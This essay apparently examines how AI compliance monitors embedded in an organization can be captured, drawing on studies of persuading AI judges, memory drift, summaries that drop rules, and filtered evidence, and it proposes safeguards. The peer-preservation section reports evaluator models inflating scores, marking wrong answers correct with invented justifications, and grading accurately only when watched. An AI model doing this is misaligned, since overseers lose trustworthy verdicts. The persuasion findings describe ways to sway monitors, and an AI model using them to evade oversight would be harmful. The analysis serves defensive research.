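Larger studies strongly suggest that explanations can change AI judges' verdicts. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and a candidate answer, sometimes with an explanation. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when there was no explanation and 29.7% when there was an ordinary one. Explanations that used persuasion techniques had about the same effect, so a plant would not need to write manipulative replies to sway such a judge.

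The explanations also made judges less likely to reject correct answers: the rate fell from 23.3% to 12.6%. To find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or merely more lenient, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

*d′* = z(*C*) − z(*I*)

*c* = ½[z(*C*) + z(*I*)]

Here *C* is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, *I* is the share of correct answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means the judge is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. Ordinary explanations lowered *c* by 0.39 on average without clearly changing *d′*, so the judges became more lenient. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges also accepted more correct answers. An agency that tracked only its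 monitor's accuracy could miss this kind of shift.

A monitor can be swayed even when it can open the records itself. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges tools to inspect other agents' work, then added a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's otherwise correct verdicts. In one example, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then deferred to the "expert" and failed the work. For the two Claude models in the study, 67–75% of the harmful changes followed this pattern, in which the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it.

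Telling the judge in the note that a fault existed swayed it much more than asking it to check for the fault. By analogy, "our compliance team has confirmed that there was no stock" would be more dangerous to a monitor than "please check whether there was stock."

Brown and colleagues also found that notes alleging failure did more damage than notes alleging success on four of five datasets. This is evidence against a general bias toward leniency, and a monitor that received mostly accusations might become too harsh. But an embedded monitor would get most of its notes from the organization, which has little reason to accuse itself. The monitor's errors could favor the organization even if the model was equally easy to sway in either direction.

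Whether a model accepts a counterargument can also depend on how it is presented. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) gave eight models counterarguments to their answers on multiple-choice questions. On average, the models adopted the counterargument 56.1% of the time when it came as a user's reply, and 43.6% of the time when they saw it side by side with their original answer and had to choose between them. One of the eight models, GPT-4o mini, showed the opposite pattern. A monitor that objects and then hears back from the plant is in the same situation as the models that received a user's reply.

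Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, tested a similar exchange with AI referees of scientific papers. After a confident rebuttal with no new evidence, the referees raised their scores by an average of about half a point on a ten-point scale, and no paper's score fell.

Persistence changes more verdicts if the persuader adapts its arguments. In *Jagged Judges*, repeating the same mild challenge for ten turns changed almost no more verdicts after the second turn, while a persuader model that fitted each new argument to the conversation kept changing more through the tenth. Scripted challenges changed 25–71% of verdicts, and the adaptive persuader changed 62–91%. Most of the changes were away from the correct answer. This is partly because the test challenged correct verdicts as well as wrong ones, but an organization that contests every finding against it would also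 challenge correct ones.

### Judges that resist

Some models resist persuasion much better than others. In *Jagged Judges*, GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts after a single challenge, while Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%, only slightly more than it did without any challenge. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted the explanations Cai and colleagues tested. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted them in the main test but not on a second set of images.

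Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models on legal questions on which appeal judges had disagreed. Each model decided a case and then received an argument for the other side. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their decisions in 6–19% of trials, depending on the settings. One version of Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, changed up to 93% of its decisions.

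With a large reasoning budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of trials when it saw only the case and the opposing argument, but in 55% when it also saw its own earlier decision. GPT-5.1, by contrast, became less likely to change its decision when it saw the earlier one. A monitor reading a reply to its objection normally has that objection in its context, so an agency that tested its model without it could badly misjudge how the model would behave in use.

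### A lenient supervisor in Anthropic's shop

Most of these judges only had to give a verdict on a test item. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent called Claudius ran small shops in the company's offices. In the second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic added an AI manager named Seymour Cash, partly to stop Claudius from handing out discounts and free items.

Seymour Cash, the manager, refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up all the revenue from a sale. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, so the manager would have seemed strict to anyone who judged it by the number of discounts.

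This shows that Seymour Cash was lenient, but it may have been just as lenient on its first day. Anthropic gives no figures on whether the approval rate rose as the two agents worked together. Some of the requests may also have deserved approval. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful.

The two agents also shared blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to their running on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. If a plant's purchasing agents and its monitor ran on the same model, a flawed argument that convinced the agents might convince the monitor for the same reasons.

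### What reminders can do

Krishnan's results suggest that an integrity reminder, which takes only a few lines of text, may be worth including. Other prompt-based fixes have had mixed results. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques on judges of mathematical solutions and found that some prompts weakened the effect, but much of it remained. When Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively, Gemma 3-12B rejected 22.7 percentage points more of the wrong answers, while InternVL3.5-8B rejected slightly fewer.

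Prompts can also make a judge too resistant to correction. The light safeguards that Brown and colleagues tried reduced harmful changes of verdict, but they also led judges to disregard notes that would have corrected their mistakes. A general reminder leaves the monitor to decide whether a note is misleading or corrective, and the monitor may already have accepted the organization's view on that.

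### Allowing a change only on new evidence

Krishnan describes a stricter safeguard for cases where the monitor has objected that a required condition lacks support. The monitor may then change its verdict to compliant only if the organization supplies admissible evidence that the condition holds, or if the monitor explicitly withdraws the condition as a requirement and explains why. Krishnan calls this rule extremely stringent and reports no test of it.

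Krishnan also raises a strong objection to this, which is that good explanations should change minds even when they contain no new facts. People often see the same records differently after someone points out a connection, and nobody can list in advance every argument that might matter. Suttle and Lillis similarly argue that a fair hearing in court requires a judge who is open to persuasion, though not so open that the better advocate always wins.

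Experiments give the objection some support. The models that Kim and Khashabi tested adopted a fully reasoned counterargument 66.4% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and 45.2% of the time when it was right. They often gave up correct answers, but the arguments still helped them find errors. Strictly requiring sources can also cause errors. In *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), a judge built on the model phi4 accepted 99% of true new facts that came with a source and none that came without one. A monitor like that would report a violation by every honest buyer who phoned the vendors but kept no record.

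The rule is easier to defend if one looks at what different replies contribute. The plant might answer the objection about pump seals in any of these ways:

| The plant's reply | What the monitor should do |
|---|---|
| A call log showing that certified vendors had no stock | Change the verdict if the log is reliable |
| A pointer to a vendor's out-of-stock notice that was already in the file | Change the verdict, although the evidence is not new |
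| An argument that the regulation requires no inquiry in an emergency | Withdraw the condition openly, or refer the question to the agency |
| A statement that buyers always phone, or that the line would have stopped | Keep the objection |
| A promise to log calls from next month | Keep the objection for this order |

The overlooked notice shows that "new" is slightly the wrong test. A calculation using delivery dates already in the file to prove that no certified vendor could have met the deadline would show the same thing. Both the notice and the calculation support the missing condition, and someone else can check them. The rule should therefore accept evidence that the monitor missed or failed to understand, as long as the reply identifies it. This addresses much of Krishnan's concern about old facts in a new light, while still excluding replies that only make the gap sound less important.

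Arguments about what the regulation means are harder to handle. A monitor that has accepted a bad argument can write a withdrawal as easily as a caveat, but a withdrawal names the condition the monitor has dropped, so the agency can find, count and overrule withdrawals. It is safer to keep the condition in force until the agency answers. The plant can still get the condition dropped with a good argument, but it has to persuade the agency. This causes delays, especially in the first months, when many questions about interpretation would be new.

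The monitor also should not be the only judge of whether a reply counts as evidence, since the reply may already have persuaded it. Krishnan used a separate scorer for this. The scorer could compare the objection and the reply side by side, which gave the best balance of good and bad changes in Kim and Khashabi's study.

The agency could also have a second AI argue against the plant. Suttle and Lillis argue that hearing two sides largely removes a model's tendency to agree with the only party speaking. The more skilled advocate still has an advantage. When they matched their strongest advocate against their weakest, the stronger one won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. The agency would therefore need an advocate about as good as the plant's.

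Honest buyers can clear their orders by keeping call logs, so the rule should burden them less over time. But a dishonest purchasing agent would also learn that a log clears an order, and would have a reason to invent one. The agency would have to check some of the logged calls with the vendors.

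## Memory: how past dealings shape later judgments

Persistent memory can turn a single generous verdict into a lasting shift in a monitor's judgment. For example, if a plant persuades its monitor to clear a doubtful order, and the monitor records that verdict and rereads it when the next order arrives, the earlier verdict can make the monitor more likely to clear that one too.

### From one verdict to the next

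The monitor's memory works in a cycle. The monitor summarizes each case it observes, stores the summary, and retrieves it when a similar case comes up. It then judges the new case with the old one in its context and stores the new verdict. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* that an error in a fixed database affects a single lookup, while errors in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting persist and accumulate. Their paper is a conceptual framework, so it does not measure how quickly this happens.

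The monitor at the pump-seal plant reported a gap in a file as a violation in its first month, but cleared another file with the same gap in its fourteenth month. The following history of the months between is invented.

| Month | Evidence that certified vendors had no stock | What the monitor retrieves | Verdict | What the monitor stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The buyer's bare statement | Nothing | Violation | "No proof of a stock check. Violation." |
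| 3 | A written notice from one vendor, and the manager's word that the buyer phoned the other two | The note from month 1 | Complies | "Exception accepted. One vendor confirmed in writing, others checked by phone." |
| 5 | The buyer's word that someone phoned all three | The note from month 3 | Complies | "Exception accepted on phone checks, as in month 3." |
| 8 | No new case; the monitor condenses its notes | All notes on emergency orders | None | "Buyers here check stock by phone. Accept exceptions on this basis." |
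| 14 | The buyer's bare statement | The summary from month 8 | Complies | "Emergency exception, consistent with site practice." |

The verdict in month 3 is generous but defensible, since one vendor did confirm in writing. But the monitor's evidence is already lopsided. The manager wrote an account of the phone calls in the file, and nothing there would show if a call was never made. When the monitor then shortens the case to two sentences, the conclusion fits easily, but the reasons for hesitating take more room.

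A monitor can also lose information when it stores new memories. Lam and colleagues describe agents that add, update and delete their own memory entries. If the monitor saves the verdict from month 3 as an update to its earlier note on stock checks, the words "no proof" disappear from its memory.

Many agents search their memory for the entries most similar to the case at hand. An emergency order for seals resembles an emergency order for gaskets more than it resembles the text of a regulation, so the search is likely to return an earlier clearance. Some designs also let old entries fade. Lam and colleagues describe a formula that gives each entry the weight

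*w* = exp(−(*t*/*η*)^*κ*)

where *t* is the time since the agent last successfully retrieved the entry, *η* sets how fast the weight falls, and *κ* sets the shape of the curve. With *η* at ten weeks and *κ* at 1, a clearance that the monitor retrieved last week has a weight of 0.90, and a violation that it has not retrieved for twenty weeks has a weight of 0.14. This makes sense for an assistant, whose useful notes are mostly the ones it keeps using. In a monitor, it would keep the precedents fresh and let the old objection fade.

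By month 5 the monitor has one precedent for accepting phone checks. Storing its new verdict gives it a second, although that one rests entirely on the first. The summary in month 8 turns a record of what the monitor did into an instruction about what to do. In month 14, the buyer does not even claim that anyone phoned, but the instruction takes the place of that claim.

Courts follow precedent too, and a monitor that treated identical files differently from month to month would be unfair to the plant. But a court publishes the facts that limited its ruling, and the losing side can appeal. Nobody with a reason to object to the month 3 verdict reads the file behind it. The plant is satisfied with the verdict, and the agency sees only "complies" in a weekly report.

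### How a small bias grows

An example with invented numbers shows how the cycle could develop over time. Suppose the monitor's notes on borderline files start with one violation and one clearance, and it clears each new borderline file with a probability equal to the share of clearances in its notes so far. This magnifies luck but does not, on its own, favor the plant. An early clearance or two makes further clearances more likely, and an early violation makes them less likely. Across many plants, some monitors end up strict and others lenient, while clearances still average half.

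Suppose the plant contests every violation and wins 12% of the time, a rate taken from Krishnan's experiment on persuasion. A monitor without memory that started from even odds on every file would keep reporting 44% of borderline files as violations. A monitor with memory also records each reversal in its notes as a clearance. Its expected rate of reported violations falls to about 30% after 60 files and about 23% after 600, even though the plant gets no better at arguing. The rate moves in the plant's favor because the plant contests only violations, and it keeps falling because the monitor learns from its own reversals.

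A real model would not follow its notes this mechanically, but how closely it follows them matters a great deal. An agency could measure this by giving copies of the monitor the same file but different sets of past verdicts.

### What summaries leave out

An agent that works for months cannot keep everything in its context. When the text gets too long, the software around the model usually replaces the older part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. They design it to preserve what the agent needs for its current task, so the summary may leave out a rule from weeks ago that seems unrelated.

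*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested how compaction affects whether models follow rules. Each of seven models received a rule from its organization, did a long stretch of harmless work, and then got a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule when it was in full view, but after one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of runs. They broke it in 38% of the runs where an independent AI judge found the rule missing from the compacted text, and in none of the 90 runs where the judge found it there. Over four rounds of compaction, the violation rate rose from 0% to 78%.

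Compaction raised violations most for rules that a model would have no reason to follow unless told to. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies but by only 6 for safety norms, such as not deleting a production database, which models tend to observe anyway. Violations of one company policy, a $100 spending limit, rose by 43 points. The rule about certified vendors is equally arbitrary to a model.

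After a single compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 4% of runs, and DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 reached 59%. But GLM-5.1's good result depended on the summaries it wrote. When Chen gave it summaries written by DeepSeek-V4, it broke the rules in 53% of runs on company policies, compared with 7% when it used its own. An agency that tests its monitor should therefore also test the model that condenses the notes, which could be a different and cheaper one.

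The regulation would normally sit in the monitor's standing instructions. Chen found no loss for rules in the system message, which this kind of software usually leaves alone, but a 45-point rise in violations for rules stored as memory entries. So the agency can protect the text of the regulation fairly easily, but qualifications attached to past verdicts, such as "one vendor confirmed in writing," are harder to protect because they exist only in the monitor's memory. Chen tested agents that carry out tasks and did not test whether a monitor loses such qualifications. Like the rules that vanished, though, they can be left out of a summary that still looks complete.

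More rules survived in longer summaries: 88% with a budget of 300 words, compared with 23% with 15 words. Even at 88%, losses would add up. If the monitor condensed its notes every month, and a qualification had an independent 88% chance of surviving each time, the qualification would have about a 22% chance of lasting a year.

Chen's remedy is to keep the rule outside the compaction and reinsert it word for word after every summary. This took about 47 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) and brought violations back to zero, while the models still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. But the method only works for constraints that someone can state as a quotable rule. To save the qualification from month 3, someone would have had to recognize at the time that it would matter.

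### Beliefs after long talks and long reading

Precedents and lost qualifications affect particular kinds of case. A model may also absorb the general outlook on suppliers, regulators and risk found in the plant's messages and records, even when no precedent covers the point it has to decide.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked the same question again. They measured the share of either/or answers that switched sides, movement on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, and changes in the models' choices between actions that implied one view or the other. For example, a model with a view on veganism might have to pick a restaurant.

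After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and risky requests, GPT-5 switched sides on 54.7% of questions. Its agreement shifted by an average of 29 points, and its choice of action changed in 40.6% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 switched only 24.9% of its stated answers but changed 40.0% of its actions. A model's stated views are therefore an imperfect guide to its actions. An agency that interviewed its monitor about its principles might find them unchanged even though its verdicts had shifted.

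These rates come from a demanding test. Geng and colleagues chose safety questions that one model had agreed to help with and the other had refused, then had each model try to convince the other in a debate. The reading test used milder questions on 51 political topics, such as gun control and single-use plastics, and the models read long texts by or about political figures and thinkers. After reading, Grok 4 switched 27.2% of its answers, GPT-5 switched 13.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B switched 6.7%. The answers tended to move toward the politics of the text.

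Part of any such figure is noise, because a model may answer differently when asked the same question again. But chance probably explains little of GPT-5's shift after reading whole texts, since it switched only 1.7% of its stated answers when it did its own research on the web instead. Geng and colleagues think research had less effect because the models kept short excerpts and summaries. A monitor that reads everything the plant writes is more like the models that read whole books.

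Geng and colleagues tested whether facts or framing changed models' answers by blanking out the sentences most relevant to each question. On a selected set of conservative texts, Grok 4 switched 90% of its answers after reading the originals, and still switched 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. They conclude that the broader framing matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also switched 77–90% of its answers when it read only the relevant sentences, so for this model either the framing or the facts seem to have been enough. Each percentage is based on only about thirty answers. If the finding about framing holds up, removing every note about a disputed vendor would not remove the plant's influence on how the monitor judges that vendor.

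A changed answer isn't necessarily a worse one. People change their minds about gun control after reading a good book, and political questions have no settled answers to check a model against. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, caused by new evidence, from drift, caused by one party repeatedly nudging the other. It studied the reverse situation, a model tracking a user's changing opinions, and found that models good at adapting to the user were bad at resisting drift, while models that kept to the facts missed legitimate changes. An agency could face the same dilemma when choosing between a monitor that adapts to its plant and one that does not. To tell revision from drift in the monitor, the agency would need questions with known answers, but Geng and colleagues' questions have none.

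They also asked their second question straight after the discussion or reading, so the results do not show whether a shift would last until the next week's cases. With persistent memory, the shift might not need to last in the model, because the notes would bring back the plant's outlook each time. All of the models date from 2025, and newer ones could be steadier, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was when *Jagged Judges* tested it under argument. But a model that resists a single challenge could still shift over a year of reading.

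### Whether the drift levels off

It would be natural to expect a monitor to drift further the longer it serves. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift within a conversation tends to level off instead. They compared three open-weight models with GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for how to stay on task. At every turn, they calculated how differently the two models would continue the same conversation, using a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then described its course as

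*D*ₜ₊₁ = *D*ₜ + *g*(*D*ₜ) + *η*ₜ − *δ*ₜ

where *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*, *g* is a systematic push that depends on the current divergence, *η* is noise, and *δ* is the effect of any reminder. If *g* becomes negative when the divergence is large, the model gets pulled back toward a stable level.

The divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range in the tests, which included simulated customers shopping and booking flights. Restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the divergence. For Llama 3.1 8B, its estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6, although in some runs drift resumed after the reminder.

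This is evidence against a monitor drifting without limit, but the test conditions were quite different from those of a monitor embedded in an organization. The models were small, and the conversations lasted around ten turns. Dongre and colleagues estimated the pull by checking whether divergence tended to fall after a high reading, but noise alone would produce some of that, since an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. Their reference model read the same conversation as the model under test, so if a plant's records had swayed both equally, the divergence would not have changed.

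Drift that levels off can still be harmful, depending on where it stops. Suppose the monitor in the earlier calculation gave its notes only half the weight and otherwise judged each borderline file afresh, with even odds. It would settle at a rate of about 39% of these files reported as violations, compared with 44% if it had no memory. The fresh judgment acts as the restoring pull, so the loss is much smaller than for a monitor that relies on its notes alone. But the rate would stay at that lower level, and a lasting shift is enough for capture even if it stops growing.

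Geng and colleagues found both patterns in the same models. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were subjected to one-sided persuasion, their stated beliefs changed in the first few rounds and then stabilized, but the actions they chose kept changing through the tenth round. An agency that looked only at a monitor's stated views might conclude too early that the monitor had stopped changing.

### When the grader has worked with the graded

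A monitor's memory also records who has been helpful. Relationships are important in Kwak's account of human regulators, and one set of experiments bears on whether a record of good relations can affect a model's grading.

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues had eight models evaluate another AI agent at a fictional company. The agent did poor work, and an accurate score would lead to its shutdown. The evaluator also learned about its past dealings with the agent, in one version only from a memory summary it retrieved before starting, much as a monitor would. Nobody asked the evaluators to protect the agent, but they inflated scores to keep their peers above the shutdown threshold. Across the study's tests, models did more to protect peers that had been cooperative.

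Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro worked out that marking wrong answers as correct would raise the score enough to protect the other model, then made up elaborate technical reasons for doing so. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly, refusing tasks that would end in a shutdown and appealing to the trust it had built with the other agent. An agency would notice a monitor that refused to give a verdict, but it could easily mistake an invented technical justification for a careful one.

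Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved this way. The study mentions role-playing, imitation of patterns in training data, and an overly broad idea of harm learned in safety training as possible explanations. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute who was not involved in the study, called the idea of solidarity among models "a bit too anthropomorphic" in *AI models lie cheat and steal to protect other models* (2026).

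The setup may also have encouraged the behavior. Google DeepMind found that earlier demonstrations of models protecting themselves from shutdown depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and that the behavior almost disappeared without such language. Song replied that her team's prompts contained none. That answers the objection about prompts, but the fictional company's files still create a dramatic scene by describing both a trusted colleague and its imminent shutdown, and a model may recognize this.

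Other researchers later repeated the experiments with five of the models and confirmed that a better working history generally led to more protection, though for Gemini 3 Flash the size of the effect differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. They also ran a test that bears on whether models protect AI peers out of solidarity. They kept the history the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. Across the four models tested this way, protection of the human and of the AI did not differ significantly.

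This makes the finding more relevant to embedded monitors, because an agency could worry less about a plant run by people if models protected only other models. It also casts doubt on a remedy proposed in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026), which is to hide the identity of the models being evaluated from the model that supervises them. If people receive the same protection, hiding that a purchasing agent is an AI would not be enough, and the monitor would also have to lose its memory of working with the agent.

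The evidence supports only a limited claim about grading. Evaluators protected even uncooperative peers to some degree, so part of the inflation came from the severity of the outcome rather than the relationship. A monitor's verdict on pump seals would more likely lead to a fine than to a shutdown or a dismissal, and the effect could be much weaker when less is at stake. Some models also scored accurately only when they believed humans were watching, which in a monitor would be collusion with the plant rather than capture by it.

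### The monitor's own earlier verdicts

People often defend a decision because they made it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models do something similar when they review their own work. A model wrote a fix for a software bug and then rated whether the fix was correct, either in the same response or in the next turn of the conversation, depending on the condition. For comparison, it rated the same fix in a new conversation where the code arrived as part of a user's message.

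Khullar and colleagues measured discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a rater scores a randomly chosen good fix above a randomly chosen bad one. A perfect rater gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated its work in the same response. It ranked a bad fix above a good one in about one in a hundred pairs in a new conversation, and about one in nine in the same response. Most of the decline came from higher ratings for bad fixes, while ratings for good fixes stayed roughly accurate.

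Other tests produced larger changes. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own last action. Longer reasoning did not consistently help.

These results are only weak evidence that a monitor will defend its old verdicts in the same way. The models were rating code and actions, not verdicts on someone else's conduct. When Khullar and colleagues put a fix in a new conversation and stated that the model had written it, the ratings barely changed. Notes that a monitor reads back months later look more like that condition than like the previous turn of a conversation. The study did not test long sessions or summarized transcripts, which would be closer to a monitor's work.

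Whether an earlier verdict makes a monitor less likely to change its mind may also depend on the model. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way more readily when it could see its earlier decision.

The inference is stronger for a monitor that runs as one continuous conversation, where its earlier verdicts remain in its own turns. An agency could easily avoid that design by starting a new conversation for every case and supplying the old verdicts as documents, which is similar to what Khullar and colleagues advise for monitors in general. This would deal with any favoritism toward the monitor's own work, but not with the note from month 8, because a different model that read "accept exceptions on this basis" could follow it just as readily as the monitor that wrote it.

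## Selected evidence and shifting norms: how the monitor's idea of normal moves

The monitor's verdicts can come to favor the plant even if the plant never argues with the monitor and every file is read with the same model and instructions. The plant influences which orders reach the monitor, and the monitor judges what is normal at the site from the orders it has seen.

### Five improper orders out of twenty

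Say the plant places 100 emergency orders in a quarter, and 20 of them are improper. The monitor receives all 80 proper orders but only 5 of the improper ones. About 6% of the 85 orders it receives are improper, while the true rate is 20%.

This can happen without anyone hiding anything. The purchasing software might forward only complete files, and buyers who skip the stock check probably leave more files incomplete. Staff might also put awkward purchases on a company credit card because it is quicker, and the monitor may have no access to card purchases.

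The monitor could judge all 85 files correctly and still mislead the agency about the plant. More careful reasoning would not help, because very different plants could have produced the same 85 files. Let *p* be the true share of improper orders and *s* the share of improper orders that reach the monitor, and assume that all proper orders reach it. Then

improper files seen ÷ proper files seen = *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

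In the example, the left side is 5/80, or 0.0625. The right side has the same value for three different plants: the one described, where *p* is 20% and *s* is 25%; an honest one that forwards everything and has a true rate of about 6%; and a terrible one where half of all orders are improper and the plant forwards one in sixteen of those. The monitor can suspect a filter and guess at *s*, but its estimate of *p* is only as good as that guess.

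A single outside fact can narrow the range of possible improper orders. If the bank tells the monitor that the plant paid for 100 emergency orders, the monitor can calculate that 15 are missing and that between 5 and 20 were improper.

The monitor makes further errors when it applies the rate it learned from filtered evidence to orders that did not come through the filter. Suppose the agency sends it a file obtained from a vendor, and files of that kind are three times as common among improper orders as among proper ones. If the monitor starts from the true rate of 20%, it will put the chance that the order is improper at 43%, but if it starts from 6%, it will put it at only 16%. Strictly speaking, this monitor is misled rather than captured, since its belief fits the evidence it has. It would be captured if it kept using the 6% after the missing files had turned up.

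### Drawing orders at random

The agency can get around an unknown filter by choosing orders at random and demanding their files. It draws them from a full list compiled from a source the plant does not control, such as bank payments or vendors' invoices. If 15 of 100 orders never reached the monitor, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them 97% of the time. The sample also gives a rough estimate of the rate of improper orders. If 20 of the 100 were improper, it would contain four on average, though two or six would not be surprising. The engineers in Gujarat who rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' pollution readings relied on the same principle.

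The agency should draw its sample only after the plant has closed its records for the period, or buyers will take more care with the orders they expect it to check. It should also ask the vendor for its copy of the correspondence, because the plant could complete its own file after receiving the request. Sampling can't find an order that is missing from the list, for instance because the plant paid for it from an account the agency doesn't know about.

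Random draws are also a better basis for adjusting the monitor's instructions. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied AI judges that scored conversations between customers and shopping chatbots. They note that a judge can stop agreeing with human graders just because the cases it receives have changed. In one of their tests, a prompt tuned on earlier feedback made 58% smaller errors than the original prompt. When the mix of good and bad conversations changed abruptly, its errors became 12% larger than the original's, and further tuning only partly reduced them. The study did not establish why this happened, but overfitting to the earlier cases is an obvious possible cause. An agency that tuned its monitor on the 85 files would risk similar errors on the missing 15.

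Random sampling corrects for selected evidence but doesn't correct the monitor's standard for judging it. A monitor that has come to accept unsupported statements about stock will accept them in randomly drawn files too.

### A norm that follows conduct

A monitor needs some idea of what is usual at its site in order to notice anything unusual. It would be natural to let it update that idea as it goes. Suppose it tracks the share of exceptions that lack proof of a stock check. The share starts at 10%, which the monitor takes as normal, and conduct worsens by *r* percentage points a week. Each week the monitor also moves its norm toward the current share by a fraction *a* of the gap between them. Then

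gap next week = (1 − *a*) × gap this week + *r*

The gap stops growing when it reaches *r*/*a*, because the monitor then closes as much of it each week as the plant opens. With *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.4, the gap settles at 8 points, so an alarm set to sound at a gap of 10 points never does.

| Week | Exceptions without proof | Monitor's norm | Gap from the monitor's norm | Gap from the original 10% |
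|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 25 | 20% | 14% | 6 points | 10 points: alarm |
| 50 | 30% | 23% | 7 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 50% | 42% | 8 points | 40 points |

A monitor that kept the original 10% as its norm would raise an alarm in week 25. The monitor with the moving norm still raises no alarm after two years, when half of all exceptions go through without proof. It would catch a sudden jump of 10 points, but it misses any steady rise slower than half a point a week.

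Slower updating helps, but it also prolongs false alarms after a legitimate change. With *a* = 0.02, the alarm sounds in week 35. But if the share jumps by 15 points for a good reason, such as a vendor's website no longer showing stock levels, the monitor that updates by 5% a week raises false alarms for 8 weeks, and the one that updates by 2% does so for 21. A norm that never moves would cause false alarms until someone changed it.

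Using both is sensible. Comparing conduct with a moving norm can reveal sudden changes, while comparing it with the original level, or another reference that conduct at the plant cannot shift, reveals slow ones. The numbers here are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* for an AI monitor, and a language model's idea of normal is unlikely to follow such a simple formula. But a monitor will miss slowly worsening conduct whenever its norm catches up fast enough.

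### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a human version of this drift in a 1996 book on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage the seals, but engineers had found such damage after earlier flights. They analyzed it each time and judged the risk acceptable, and each safe return seemed to support that judgment. Damage that would once have been alarming became an expected result of flying. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

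In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed their organization's procedures and believed they were being careful. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Vaughan's idea to companies that build AI and contrasts it with the "amoral calculator" explanation, in which bad actors knowingly gamble with safety. An organization can be more comfortable with that explanation because it can reject it by pointing to its good intentions.

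Outcomes matter here in a way the formula doesn't capture. At the plant, uncertified seals usually work. Forty emergency orders with no leaks give the monitor some evidence that the seals are sound, but no evidence about whether anyone checked with certified vendors or about the environmental management that the certificate covers. If the monitor's notes record "no problems arose" after each order, the practice will look better, even though the lack of problems is irrelevant to the rule. Vaughan reconstructed a single disaster from documents and interviews, so the case shows how such drift can happen but not how often it does. Whether AI monitors drift this way is an open question.

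### When violations become rare

Judgment can also shift the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked 84 students to act as an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short research proposals. Some proposals were ambiguous, such as giving volunteers an herb that causes itching and telling them it is a remedy for itching. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% during the task. As these proposals became rare, the students' concept of "unethical" widened, and they began to reject ambiguous proposals of a kind they had earlier approved. The other students' judgments did not change.

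Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the in-between dots blue, even when the researchers warned them of the change or paid them to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the in-between ones blue.

If an AI monitor behaved like these participants, the two processes described so far would move its standard in opposite directions. If a plant kept its improper orders out of sight, violations would look rare and the monitor would become stricter about borderline orders. It would become more lenient if the plant's conduct worsened in plain view, because violations would be common. The stricter standard would not make up for the filter, though, since the monitor would apply it to the proper orders it received and would not see the 15 improper ones.

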